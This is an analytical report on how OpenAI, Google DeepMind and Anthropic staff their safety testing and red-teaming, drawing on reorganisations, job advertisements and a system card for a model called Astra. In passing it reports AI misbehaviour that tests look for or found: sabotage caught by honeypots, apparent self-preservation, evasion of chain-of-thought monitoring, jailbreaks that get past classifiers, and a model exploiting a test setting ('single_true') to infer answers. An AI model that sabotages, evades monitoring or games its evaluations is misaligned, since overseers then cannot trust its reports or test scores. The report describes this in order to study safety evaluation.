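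Accountability is the other main argument for a central team. The Next Web argued that a named team "owned" the decision on whether a model had reached a critical threshold, and that regulators, reporters and the company's own staff could point to that team afterwards. This overstates what Preparedness controlled, since the company's leadership makes the final decision. But leaders depend on the evidence they receive, and if a threshold decision was wrong, it would help to know who designed the tests and who knew their weaknesses.

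OpenAI's history offers only limited support for relying on a central team, because a team can have a name and a mandate and still lack the resources or information it needs. In 2023 the company promised 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Fortune later reported that the team never received that share, and OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024. A former employee told the newsletter Obsolete, in a report published in April 2025, that details of safety procedures were "very siloed", which made it hard to tell what the company had promised or who was working on it. The employee may well have been describing a time when Preparedness had its own head and staff.

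The main argument for placing specialists beside the people who build models is speed. Chen wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. The Next Web noted that a central function can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them, partly because the people who write the assessments aren't the ones who know the model best. Working near the developers also helps with elicitation, because an engineer who knows how OpenAI trained a model last week has a better idea of which tools and prompts will bring out its abilities, and can repair a broken test the same day.

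The drawback is a loss of independence. Critics cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* argue that a safety team inside the research organisation has less leverage to delay or block a product. This objection applies mainly to the reorganisation under Glaese in early July. If Chen's memo covered Preparedness, the team would have reported through research from then on even if OpenAI had kept it whole, so reuniting it wouldn't restore its independence from research.

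OpenAI's announcement about Astra on 7 August came about a week after the reported disbandment, which is consistent with the argument for speed. But most of the tests behind it must date from the old structure, so the announcement is weak evidence about the new one. Better evidence will be whether the subject leaders develop good tests for dangers that nobody had planned for in 2025, which could take a year or more to find out.

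The two arguments are strongest for different parts of the work. People who build and run tests benefit from being close to the model, while those who judge the results benefit from some distance from the people who want to release it. OpenAI could have both if its specialists worked alongside the model's developers and the Safety Advisory Group was strong and independent. The group's membership and powers would then matter more than what happens to the Preparedness team, but outsiders know very little about who is in the group.

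### Testing time as a measure of staffing

Without a headcount, the time testers get with each model roughly indicates how much human work goes into testing it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that the company's practices "continue to be really rigorous" and suggested that descriptions of reduced testing weren't very fair. In the reply Obsolete published, the spokesperson referred it to the new version of the framework but didn't say how long testing took.

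Automation can partly justify a shorter testing schedule. If ten testers once had 60 working days with a model and now have five, their total time falls from 600 person-days to 50. Either automated tools do the other 550 person-days of work, or some of it doesn't get done. Tools could plausibly make up the difference for repeatable tests, because a thousand copies of a hacking task can run overnight.

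It is much less plausible for hands-on probing. Anthropic thinks an expert needs 100 hours to get to know a model, which is two and a half weeks of full-time work, and hiring more experts doesn't shorten this. Laboratory studies are also hard to fit into a few days.

A company can also save time by dropping tests rather than automating them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was broadly glad to see the framework updated but criticised OpenAI for "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He was referring to an earlier promise to test versions of a model given extra training in risky fields such as bioengineering. Skipping these tests for models whose weights OpenAI doesn't release saves a training run and the specialists' time.

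However, the reported days may cover only the last stage of testing. Testers can start on earlier versions of a model while training continues, and OpenAI was evaluating Astra well before its release. If most of the testing happens during training, a short gap between the finished model and its launch matters less. It still matters somewhat, because late training can change a model's behaviour, so earlier results may no longer hold.

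Chen's memo of July 2026 is better evidence of time pressure than the spokesperson's reply, because he was explaining the problem to his own staff. He wrote that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence", that release cycles had "come down greatly", and that coordinating safety work was harder than ever. The quoted passages describe the time between releases, not the length of testing, and give no figures. But if the number of models doubles and the number of testers stays the same, each model gets half as much human time. Robinson, whose reports came at the end of this process, made a similar complaint in his essay. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he thought OpenAI's rush from launch to launch left too little room for care.

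By November, however, OpenAI was saying that new requirements were slowing its releases. It had paused some internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The new requirements include *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Software can supply much of the evidence, but somebody still has to make the argument and somebody else has to look for flaws in it. OpenAI hasn't said whether it has hired people for this work or assigned it to existing staff.

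## Google DeepMind's safety and red-teaming groups

Google has for years spread its safety testing over several teams, the kind of arrangement OpenAI's critics worried about. Some of these teams belong to Google DeepMind, which trains the Gemini models, and others to central departments that serve the whole company. The table draws on company documents, remarks by a team lead and press reports from 2024 to 2026. In the table, "probably" marks answers that Google's documents suggest but don't state.

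| Group | Main job | Place in the company | Separate from Gemini's developers? | Known size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Safety and Alignment Team | Research on extreme risks; tests for sabotage by the model | DeepMind | No | 30 to 50 in 2024, with frontier safety staff |
| Frontier Safety | Assessing severe risks; helping to develop mitigations | Many teams across Google | Partly | None known |
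| Gemini Safety | Safety of current models, including automated red-teaming | DeepMind | No | None known |
| Responsibility group | Tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks; studies of chatbots' effects on people | DeepMind, then global affairs from September 2026 | Only after the move | About 90 in August 2026 |
| Content Adversarial Red Team | Hands-on attacks, especially on child safety and content safety | Probably Trust and Safety | Probably | None known |
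| Novel AI Testing team | Large-scale tests of agents and personalised features | Probably Trust and Safety | Probably | None known |
| Security teams | Attacks on AI agents; monitoring of agents inside Google | Google security | Probably | None known |

### Research on extreme risks moves into production

The AGI Safety and Alignment Team (ASAT) is DeepMind's main group for technical work on existential risk from AI, meaning risk to humanity's survival. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI roughly as capable as people across most intellectual work. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, list seven areas of work, and only two, alignment evaluations and frontier safety, are mainly about testing.

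The alignment evaluations look for signs that a model would work against the people it serves. In honeypot tests, researchers give the model a chance to sabotage something and see whether it does. They use situations from real deployments so that the model is less likely to notice it is being tested. A tool called Gram automates the search for sabotage and then tries to isolate its cause. The team also investigates suspicious behaviour in more depth. In one case, a model seemed to be trying to preserve itself, but the researchers found that ambiguous instructions explained its behaviour.

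Shah and Farquhar find that projects in this field are usually important or tractable, but rarely both. Automated auditing is very tractable, but they aren't sure it matters for existential safety. A test that a deceptive model couldn't fool would matter a lot, but they think it looks nearly impossible to build. If they are right, the tests that are easiest to automate may be the least useful for understanding the dangers this team was set up to study.

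ASAT used to avoid Gemini's day-to-day priorities because they took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to the risks of future systems. By July 2026 it was focusing more on getting its work into production. It now thinks progress on current models will carry over to the systems that will speed up AI research, because the two are probably similar enough. It also wants to be ready in case a near-future Gemini model does that research itself.

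ASAT works on *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, which Google uses to detect misuse of Gemini. After researchers invent a probe, engineers have to change many parts of the software that serves the model to install it. ASAT has also worked with Google's security teams to build monitors into Google's internal AI agents. Both projects need engineers who know Google's systems well, so the move to production has probably shifted the team's effort towards building tools.

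The change also brought ASAT closer to Gemini's developers. One of its subteams, Deep Alignment, now works with them on how training shapes the model's safety, while other ASAT members test whether the model is safe. The testers may find it harder to report that a colleague's method has failed. But a team that worked separately from the developers would struggle to get the real deployment situations that make the honeypots convincing.

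In early 2025 ASAT had four leaders, with Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, as its executive sponsor. On 5 August 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced that Demis Hassabis would step down as DeepMind's chief executive and become its chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over running DeepMind day to day while remaining Google's chief AI architect, according to The Indian Express' *Google AI chief Demis Hassabis becomes Alphabet chief scientist in leadership shakeup*. In a memo that Google published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Hassabis promised to keep advising Kavukcuoglu.

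The safety groups inside DeepMind therefore presumably answer to the executive who is also responsible for releasing Gemini. A source told Reuters, in a story carried by The Indian Express, that people expected him to make Gemini more product-oriented. When he took over, the flagship version of the latest model had missed its planned June launch and was still unreleased. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, describes a lab already under strain. It is hard to ask for another week of testing on a flagship model that is already late, though none of this shows that anyone shortened a safety test.

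### Thirty to fifty people, depending on the boundary

In 2024 one of ASAT's leads said that any figure from 30 to 50 was a defensible count of the alignment and frontier safety staff. The group had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in 2024 up to that point, or about 90% in total, which implies it had roughly 16 to 26 people at the start of 2023. The lead calculated the growth using one arbitrary boundary for who counted as part of the group, but expected other boundaries to give similar rates.

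The count, the best-known estimate of DeepMind's safety staff, left out people working on the safety of current models and on adversarial robustness (making models harder to attack). It also left out Gemini Safety, a separate team that did a lot of automated red-teaming, so it missed many of the people running automated attacks on DeepMind's models. The lead said outsiders hear little about these people because they mainly put existing techniques into practice, which doesn't lend itself to research papers. DeepMind's publications therefore understate how much evaluation engineering it does.

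Shah and Farquhar give no newer headcount. A newer figure would be hard to compare with the 2024 estimate anyway, because ASAT then did much of the frontier safety work, which has since spread to what they call "a huge number of teams across Google".

### Frontier safety becomes a job for many teams

The frontier safety staff in ASAT help write Google's Frontier Safety Framework and assess models against it. Their assessments also draw on other teams' tests. For Gemini 3 Pro, ASAT supplied the tests of stealth (whether a model can act unnoticed) and situational awareness (whether it understands its own circumstances), while partner teams supplied research on cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. ASAT also contributes to mitigations, but its role there is less central, and most of that work is unpublished.

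This arrangement lets specialists design the tests in their own subjects, but it makes the work and the responsibility for it hard to trace. A cyber specialist in a partner team might spend a month on a Gemini assessment without appearing in any count of safety staff. The partner teams also have their own managers, so there is no single reporting line, and some teams are presumably closer to Gemini's developers than others.

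ASAT has also tried to rely less on experts. Its frontier safety staff look for rough numerical measures of difficult concepts so that they can quickly make decisions that would otherwise need a specialist. ASAT worked with the research group Epoch AI on a method for combining many benchmarks into one estimate of a model's general ability. The team built it mainly to detect an acceleration in AI progress, but it also helps staff decide which models most need an assessment. Google has many models and few biosecurity experts, so this triage could save a lot of expert time. It works less well if a model is much more dangerous in one field than its general ability suggests, which only a specialist might notice.

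### More than 350 hands-on exercises

Google's clearest figure for hands-on testing comes from its Content Adversarial Red Team (CART), which is outside the frontier safety programme. CART completed over 350 exercises in 2025, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). The team tries to find risks that standard evaluations miss by imitating how malicious users might misuse a system. Its exercises covered text, audio, images, video and AI agents. The report describes CART's specialists as experts in "human-driven unstructured tests at scale", supported by automated red-teaming.

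The report does not explain what counts as an exercise where it gives the total. The total averages nearly seven exercises a week, but the labour involved depends on their size. If two people spend a day on each exercise, 350 of them would occupy about three full-time staff for a year. If five people spend a week on each, they would occupy about 38. It is also unclear whether a retest after a fix counts as a new exercise. The figure is good evidence that Google still tests by hand regularly, but not of how large that effort is.

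It is even weaker evidence about catastrophic risks. The report lists child safety and content safety among CART's main subjects, and a test of whether Gemini produces abusive images provides little evidence about whether it could help someone make a pathogen. CART probably belongs to Google's central Trust and Safety organisation, whose head, Laurie Richardson, wrote the report's foreword. That would put it outside the division that trains Gemini.

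Google's descriptions of the balance between people and software in its testing differ slightly. *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026), which announced the report, called the company's testing strategy "driven by human expertise and supported by AI-enabled automation". Richardson's foreword to the report instead described automated adversarial testing, with human experts supervising by providing "critical oversight" for the most advanced systems. The two descriptions are probably true of different teams, and CART fits the first better.

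Google formed its Novel AI Testing team to run evaluations at scale on new kinds of system, such as agents and a feature called Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini draw on a user's own data. Google has also built a sandbox that imitates websites and online attacks, because testing agents on the live internet raises safety and legal problems. It was adding "Buddy Agents", automated monitors that record what the agent under test does and check its compliance in real time. If the monitors flag the right runs, people could concentrate on those instead of watching every run.

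Security researchers at Google use a third method to test the Gemini agent in the Chrome browser. They write a varied set of attacks by hand, which language models then expand. Ahmad and colleagues described much the same loop at OpenAI.

### The responsibility group leaves DeepMind

In April 2024, Google moved the Responsible AI teams in its research division into DeepMind to bring them "closer to where the models are built and scaled", according to Google's *Building for our AI future*. At about the same time, it moved other responsibility teams into Trust and Safety, where it was investing more in testing. In August 2026, it told staff that about 90 people in DeepMind's responsibility group would move out of DeepMind in early September and join global affairs, the department that handles lobbying and public policy.

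The Wall Street Journal broke the story after seeing an internal email and message board discussions, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. The group tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks, and also studied how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects. The figure of 90 is therefore not a count of red-teamers, and nobody has published how many of them worked on weapons risks. The closest comparison at Anthropic is the whole Anthropic Institute, not the Frontier Red Team alone. The 90 shouldn't be added to ASAT's 30 to 50, because the counts are two years apart and may overlap.

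Staff feared that the move would make their research less independent and limit their access to the work of Gemini's developers. They thought that without that access, they might not know which questions to ask. Some asked to transfer to research teams staying in DeepMind, but Google refused. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) also reported concern that the group would become worse at spotting cybersecurity threats in new models.

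Google denied that its safety programmes would suffer, arguing that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would strengthen their influence on the safety of its models and products. Helen King, DeepMind's vice-president for responsibility, gave assurances about access, computing power and headcount, according to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a Russian report relaying a Quartz article.

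Those assurances address the practical half of the staff's complaint. A tester with early access to a model and enough computing power can do much the same work from another department. But official access doesn't replace hearing from colleagues over lunch that a new training method has made the model much better at chemistry. The refused transfers suggest that some of the people who knew the work best didn't think the assurances would make up for losing that informal contact.

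King's assurances don't settle the worry about the group's independence. One argument for the move is that it takes the group out of the chain of command that needs to ship Gemini. But it also puts the group under managers whose job is to represent Google's interests to governments, and who might prefer not to publish a finding that invites regulation. A team can still publish from inside a policy division, as Anthropic's Frontier Red Team did, but Google is not known to have given its responsibility group a similar mandate to publish.

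Google also kept the release decision close to the developers. According to its February 2026 progress report, DeepMind's own Launch Review forum approves new models, while other reviews cover the products that use them. On the subjects the responsibility group covers, Google has therefore moved the testers away from the model but left the people who judge the results near it. Roughly the opposite arrangement would suit both jobs, though members from outside DeepMind could give the forum some distance from the developers.

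King may be able to preserve some of the group's influence. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page, which is undated and may predate the move, lists her as co-chair of the Responsibility and Safety Council. That council reviews DeepMind's research and projects against Google's AI principles, while a separate AGI Safety Council under Legg deals with extreme risks. If King keeps her seat, the group will have a senior advocate in the division whose models it tests. However, the page says the Responsibility and Safety Council evaluates and advises, and doesn't mention any power to stop a launch.

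## Job advertisements: what the teams hire people to do

The three companies publish more about what they want new testers to do than about what their current testers do. Fourteen of their job advertisements list 85 duties in total. More than half of these involve judgement, a category that here includes a lot of coordination with other teams. About a third involve building tools, and only about a tenth involve probing a model by hand.

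### Eighty-five duties in fourteen advertisements

OpenAI's six advertisements come from two departments. Four are for Safety Systems, which includes Preparedness: *Researcher, Automated Red Teaming*, *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks*, *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* and *Head of Preparedness*. The other two, *Red Team Specialist* (for cyber) and *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist*, are for Intelligence and Investigations, a team that looks for abuse of OpenAI's products. So at least some of OpenAI's specialist red-teamers work outside Safety Systems.

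Four more are from Anthropic's Frontier Red Team: *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (RSP Evaluations)*; *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (CBRN, Biosecurity)*; *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Emerging Risks)*; and the 2026 cyber advertisement. RSP stands for Responsible Scaling Policy, and CBRN for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Anthropic's safeguards team advertised for a *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026). The last three are from Google DeepMind: *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind* (2026); *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Risk Assessment, DeepMind* (2026); and *Research Engineer, Responsibility Engineering, DeepMind*. Nine of the 14 advertisements come from the companies' own careers sites and five from copies on job boards. Those with known dates run from January 2025 to July 2026.

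Each duty in the table counts once, according to what it mainly produces. Tool building includes repeatable tests and software that protects a model, and hands-on probing includes experiments as well as attacks. Everything else, including strategy, reports and work with other teams, counts as judgement. OpenAI lists the automated red-teaming duties as six points under two headings, and each point counts as one duty.

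| Company | Role | Salary ($ thousand) | Tool building | Hands-on probing | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Automated red-teaming lead | 295–445 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| OpenAI | Cybersecurity risks researcher | 380–500 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| OpenAI | Cyber red team specialist | 198–320 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI | Biosafety red-teaming specialist | 158–320 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| OpenAI | Threat modeler | 325 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
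| OpenAI | Head of Preparedness | 555 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Anthropic | Evaluation engineer | 280–425 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Anthropic | Biosecurity scientist | 315–340 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Anthropic | Cyber engineer or scientist | 320–850 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Anthropic | Emerging risks scientist | 320–850 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Anthropic | Safeguards red team engineer | 320–405 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | Mitigations engineer | 174–252 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
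| Google DeepMind | Risk assessment engineer | 174–253 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | Responsibility engineer | not listed | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| All | | | 29 (34%) | 9 (11%) | 47 (55%) |

The judgement total probably overstates how much of the work is judgement. Most advertisements have a line or two about collaborating with colleagues or presenting results, and each of these lines counts as much as building a whole evaluation system. Three OpenAI roles (the biosafety specialist, the threat modeler and the Head of Preparedness) also account for 22 of the 47 judgement duties. Without those three, tool building leads judgement by 45% to 40%.

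The low figure for hands-on probing is more robust. Three of the nine probing duties are experiments that another coder might classify as tool building, and two of the biosafety specialist's duties could count as probing. The share ranges from 7% to 13%, depending on how these cases are classified.

Eight of the 29 tool-building duties are about protections or other defences, such as monitoring for misuse. That leaves at most 21, or a quarter of all the duties, for building tests.

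At OpenAI, software-building jobs mostly pay better than specialist red-teaming jobs. The salary range starts at $380,000 for the cybersecurity researcher, who mainly builds protections, and at $158,400 for the biosafety specialist, even though OpenAI wants that person to have at least eight years of technical CBRN experience. The gap may reflect competition for machine-learning engineers more than which work OpenAI values. Salaries are a poor basis for comparing companies because they exclude equity, which can be worth a great deal.

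### OpenAI's search for attacks that never stops

OpenAI's automated red-teaming lead will build systems that continuously look for weaknesses, starting with jailbreaks that get past the classifiers for cyber and biology. The job also includes trying to establish the worst biological planning help that a model could feasibly give, and testing whether a model can evade *chain-of-thought monitoring* (reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour).

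Suppose OpenAI's cyber team expects criminals to disguise requests for malware as routine maintenance. The lead would build software that generates many such requests, perhaps without writing any by hand, and records which ones the classifier misses. The Classifiers team would then turn those into training data and a new evaluation, retrain the classifier, and run the software against it again.

People still choose what to attack. The cyber, biology and loss-of-control teams (the last deals with AI systems that escape human control) help make that choice and define the threat models. OpenAI wants the lead to focus on serious weaknesses that nobody has covered well and to turn down work that would make little difference.

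The loop trains the classifier on attacks that the software can find. If the same software also supplies the test, the classifier's score will rise whether or not the classifier can stop other attacks, so someone outside the loop has to look for the attacks the software misses.

OpenAI's cyber specialist tests by hand what a model would let an experienced hacker do, and also builds automated tests. The specialist must tell a failed benchmark from a real danger, which depends on what attackers can already do without the model. OpenAI will take someone who is strong in either hacking or model evaluation and competent in the other. Two people with this job title could therefore spend their weeks quite differently, which makes it hard to classify even a single employee as a builder or a prober.

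In OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research* role, which is outside the sample, the researcher first creates worst-case demonstrations of how an AI system could go wrong, then develops evaluations based on them. The researcher also builds tools to automate red-teaming.

### Engineers and subject specialists at Anthropic

*Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team*, a recruiting post by team member Heaton, linked to separate openings for evaluation engineers and for specialists in autonomy, biosecurity or cyber. Biosecurity had openings for both an engineer and a scientist, so some engineers evidently work within a single subject.

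Anthropic wants its evaluation engineer to have strong Python skills and a "hacker mindset", but doesn't require expertise in any risk area or a background in AI research. The engineer builds pipelines that run thousands of variants of an evaluation, and tools that let subject experts create and run new evaluations quickly. The sample projects include test environments that handle thousands of runs at once, monitoring that detected jumps in ability during training, and an analysis system that cut evaluation time from days to minutes.

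That last project is the most direct evidence in the sample of software replacing human time, although Anthropic doesn't give the number of staff hours it saved. The engineer also contributes to the capability reports that inform release decisions, so the job includes some interpretation of results. (Anthropic also tells applicants that their code "determines" whether models get released, which is recruiting language: under its own policy, senior people make that decision.)

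The biosecurity scientist works on what the tests should measure. Anthropic asks for an advanced degree in biology or significant professional experience in biological research. The scientist reviews the research to set thresholds of concern, develops new evaluations with outside partners and explains the findings to policymakers. A day's work might include going through a threat model with a national security expert or training a model further to see whether it becomes superhuman on a test. The scientist also has to write clean Python that others can build on.

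This division makes sense if expertise is scarcer than computing time. A biologist who had to build every test environment would have less time for biology, while an engineer's environment can serve several subjects. But the two have to check each other's work, because the engineer may not notice that a test no longer measures anything dangerous, and the biologist may not notice a software failure. Neither advertisement shows how much time this checking takes.

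Anthropic raised the top salary in its advertisement for an evaluation engineer from $340,000 to $425,000. The biosecurity scientist's top salary stayed at $340,000, while the bottom rose from $280,000 in January 2025 to $315,000. Anthropic may have found experienced evaluation engineers harder to hire, or it may have opened the job to more senior people.

Of the jobs in Anthropic's five advertisements, the safeguards job involves the most attacking by hand. The engineer would imitate criminals who chain several weaknesses together, from payment fraud to the misuse of new product features, and carry an attack through from start to finish. Applicants need a public record of discoveries, such as published vulnerabilities or bug bounty reports. The Frontier Red Team's three probing duties consist of designing and running experiments, so counting only that team would miss much of Anthropic's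 demand for people who attack systems by hand.

### Building the defence and testing it at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind combines several of these jobs in its mitigations role on the Gemini Safety team. The team builds evaluations, red-teams models, and researches and deploys protections against misuse in cyber, weapons and harmful manipulation. All five of the engineer's duties count as tool building. Three involve building systems to catch misuse once Gemini is in use. One system detects dangerous requests, another looks for coordinated harm across separate users' sessions, and a third tracks persistent offenders and penalizes their accounts. The other two duties are securing AI agents, which includes building environments to test them in, and researching automated red-teaming.

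When one job combines finding weaknesses and fixing them, the fixes come sooner. An engineer who finds an attack on Monday can change the classifier on Tuesday without persuading another team that it matters. The engineer will also know how the protection works, and so where it is likely to be weak.

However, the same person may end up testing protections they built. In another version of the advertisement, Google DeepMind asks the engineer both to put protections into production and to run the pipeline that measures how well they work. Even an honest engineer who didn't think of an attack when building a protection may well not think of it when writing the test. Other teams at Google could catch the omission. For instance, the risk assessment engineer develops ways to measure risk both before and after protections are in place.

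Google's zero in the hands-on column is an artefact of the sample, because Google DeepMind does advertise hands-on red-teaming jobs. In *Senior Security Engineer, Agentic Red Team, DeepMind*, it seeks someone to attack AI agents and write code that turns each manual discovery into an automated regression test, which checks later versions for the same flaw. The person hired through *Red Teaming Lead, Responsibility* (2025) is expected to run Google DeepMind's frontier-risk red-teaming programme and do hands-on red teaming of advanced models.

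### Two jobs made mostly of judgement

OpenAI advertised for a Head of Preparedness on 18 December 2025 and listed six duties. Only one, leading the development of capability evaluations, counts as tool building. The others are to take responsibility for the overall strategy, oversee the design of protections, guide the interpretation of results, revise the Preparedness Framework, and work with other departments to apply it. OpenAI wanted the evaluations to be "scalable across rapid product cycles", so the head would rely heavily on automation but build little of it.

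OpenAI told applicants that they would lead a "small, high-impact team" and work with many people across the company. OpenAI has not published a headcount for Preparedness, and "small" is about as specific as it has been about the team's size.

The threat modeler has no tool-building duties, and none of the job's work would appear in a count of tests or attacks. OpenAI wants this person to maintain threat models for every area of misuse and for loss of control, check that the evaluations cover the severe risks, estimate how much risk remains with safeguards in place, and explain to colleagues why an expensive protection is worth having.

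### Vacancies, hours and outside experts

A team's job advertisements may not reflect its overall makeup. If a team of ten hands-on testers and two engineers hires three more engineers, all its advertisements will be for engineers, but engineers will make up only five of its 15 staff. The table lists few hands-on duties, which might mean that the companies do little probing by hand or that they already employ enough people to do it.

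The number of advertisements also only roughly indicates the number of jobs. Google DeepMind sought two engineers for its risk assessment team through one advertisement, and a company can advertise a post without ever filling it. The web address of OpenAI's automated red-teaming advertisement later showed only a general list of 818 openings, so it is unclear whether OpenAI hired anyone for the post.

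None of the 14 advertisements gives the percentage of time each duty takes, and the number of duties listed for each kind of work is little guide to it. OpenAI tells applicants for the cyber specialist job that most of their work will concern the cyber abilities of models and the safeguards on them. Testing agents for new kinds of abuse and helping with the bug bounty will each take "a portion" of their time. Those are two of the seven listed duties (29%), but together they could easily take up only a tenth of the week.

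The count includes contractors and outside experts only as people whom an employee has to manage. The biosafety specialist's duties include finding outside researchers for OpenAI's biology bounty, reviewing their applications, revising the questions they attack and judging their submissions before OpenAI pays an award. The table lists ten duties of judgement for this job and none of probing. The researchers who enter the bounty do much of the probing, and their hours may well exceed the specialist's.

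## Published test reports: what is run by software and what by people

System cards come closer than job advertisements to showing what testers do, because they list the tests a company ran on a particular model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published with the model on 3 September 2026, gives enough numbers to separate much of the software's work from the work that needed people. The table covers the subjects most relevant to severe harm.

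| Subject | Tests that software runs | Work that needs people |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, High threshold | 646 questions in four tests | Experts to write questions; 67 experts to set human baselines for three of the tests |
| Biology, Critical threshold | Four prediction tasks using laboratory data | A survey of 14 outside experts on pass marks for three tasks |
| Cyber | 1,377 challenges in five benchmarks, plus a sixth benchmark of unstated size | Internal experts to supervise long attacks on real software; outside testing by the security company Irregular |
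| AI self-improvement | 41 research bugs, 72 machine-learning problems, 12 post-training tasks and two optimisation tests | None reported during the tests |
| Alignment | 54,218 simulated coding tasks, plus smaller tests | Outside testing by Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) |
| Jailbreaks | Searches that used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours in one part alone | Four private red-teaming organisations |

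Almost all of the tasks in this testing are automated. The human work is harder to see because people did much of it before the software started or after it finished.

Google publishes less detail about its tests. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, thezvi complained that Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro described the tests only briefly and often withheld the results. He made the same complaint about parts of Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, although that card is 150 pages long.

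### Expert knowledge stored in biology tests

Astra's automated virology test depended on a lot of expert labour. Virologists wrote and reviewed its 322 questions, each of which describes a laboratory problem and asks which of several statements about it are true. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, recruited 36 virology experts to take it, and they scored 22.1% on average. OpenAI used their results to estimate that an expert at the 80th percentile would score 31%, and made that its indicative threshold. Astra scored 55.8%.

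OpenAI can now run this test on every new model without a virologist's help. The same is true of two tests on repairing faulty laboratory protocols, for which 19 and 12 scientists with doctorates set the human baselines. For one of these tests, scientists wrote down 52 protocols they had used and devised three realistic mistakes for each. These tests still depend on experts, because they reuse work that experts have already done.

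The Critical threshold is harder to test, because it concerns help with creating threats that don't exist yet. To test for it, OpenAI obtains unpublished experimental results and asks the model to predict them. In one task, Astra received measurements for about half of 411 variants of a human protein and had to predict the rest. It scored 0.40, below OpenAI's threshold of 0.60, on a scale where perfect predictions would score 1. It also fell short in the other three tasks.

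The 0.40 result comes from laboratory measurements, but OpenAI set the 0.60 threshold by judgment. It acknowledges that the choice was difficult and says it relied on internal discussion and the survey of 14 outside experts. If OpenAI had chosen 0.35, the same automated result would have counted as evidence that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI describes these thresholds as preliminary and expects to change them.

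Experts also have to judge whether an unusually high score indicates a real danger. In SecureBio's own tests, an Astra response was the first it had seen receive full marks on both criteria of a test about evading biosecurity screening. Its experts found possible problems with the method's efficiency and reliability, so they were unsure whether it would work in practice.

### Scalable evaluations and deep dives

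OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses automated tests, called Scalable Evaluations, to check whether a model has reached an indicative threshold. Experts may then carry out a slower "deep dive" to help establish whether the score reflects the model's actual capability.

OpenAI divided its cyber tests of Astra in much the same way, into automated evaluations and "expert-led assessments". The largest automated benchmark, ExploitGym, has 869 challenges in which the model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Another has 262 programs to reverse-engineer, and Astra solved 99.2% of them within four attempts. But OpenAI's definition of Critical involves developing attacks on previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", and a benchmark of known flaws provides only indirect evidence of that ability.

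In the expert-led part, OpenAI gave Astra the source code of widely used software, including a browser and the core of an operating system, and told it to find a way to break in. Astra worked in a long automated run and could use up to 64 helper agents. The experts prepared the run, supervised it for safety and checked the results, but OpenAI didn't allow them to offer knowledge or ideas or to steer the research.

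After 29 hours, Astra produced a working attack on the browser, but the experts found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the released product. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. A grader that checked only whether the attack worked would probably have recorded a success 12 hours too early. Astra's attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours. If one expert was on duty throughout, the two attacks required at most 53 hours of supervision, but OpenAI doesn't say how many experts took part or how long they spent checking the results.

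Irregular's findings were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's main benchmark, while the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Some of Astra's attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI had no formula for turning this evidence into a rating, and it made the cautious choice of rating Astra Critical. The definition requires successes against "many" hardened targets, while OpenAI had successes against a few and an outside tester had none against fully hardened ones. In biology, OpenAI's slower evidence included SecureBio's testing and earlier laboratory studies of how much AI helps people. For AI self-improvement, OpenAI reported only automated tests and concluded that Astra was below the High threshold.

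### What happens when a test reaches its maximum score

A test is *saturated* when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Astra scored 100% on the ExploitBench benchmark, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI has retired both automated tests it used to assess High cyber capability, and it is considering retiring two of the four biology tests for the High threshold.

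A perfect score can also come partly from memory. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI suspected that such knowledge had inflated the results, so it built a new version of the benchmark using only flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. The next model's training data may well include those flaws, in which case someone will have to rebuild the test again, even though running it is automated.

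Engineers also have to find out when a test is broken. When OpenAI analysed transcripts from a protein-design test, it found that some versions of the model had inferred the number of correct answers from the phrase "single_true" in a setting of the test environment. OpenAI retired the test partly for this reason. Another set of questions, about OpenAI's own research, included problems that no model could have solved under the test conditions. Neither fault would have been obvious from the scores.

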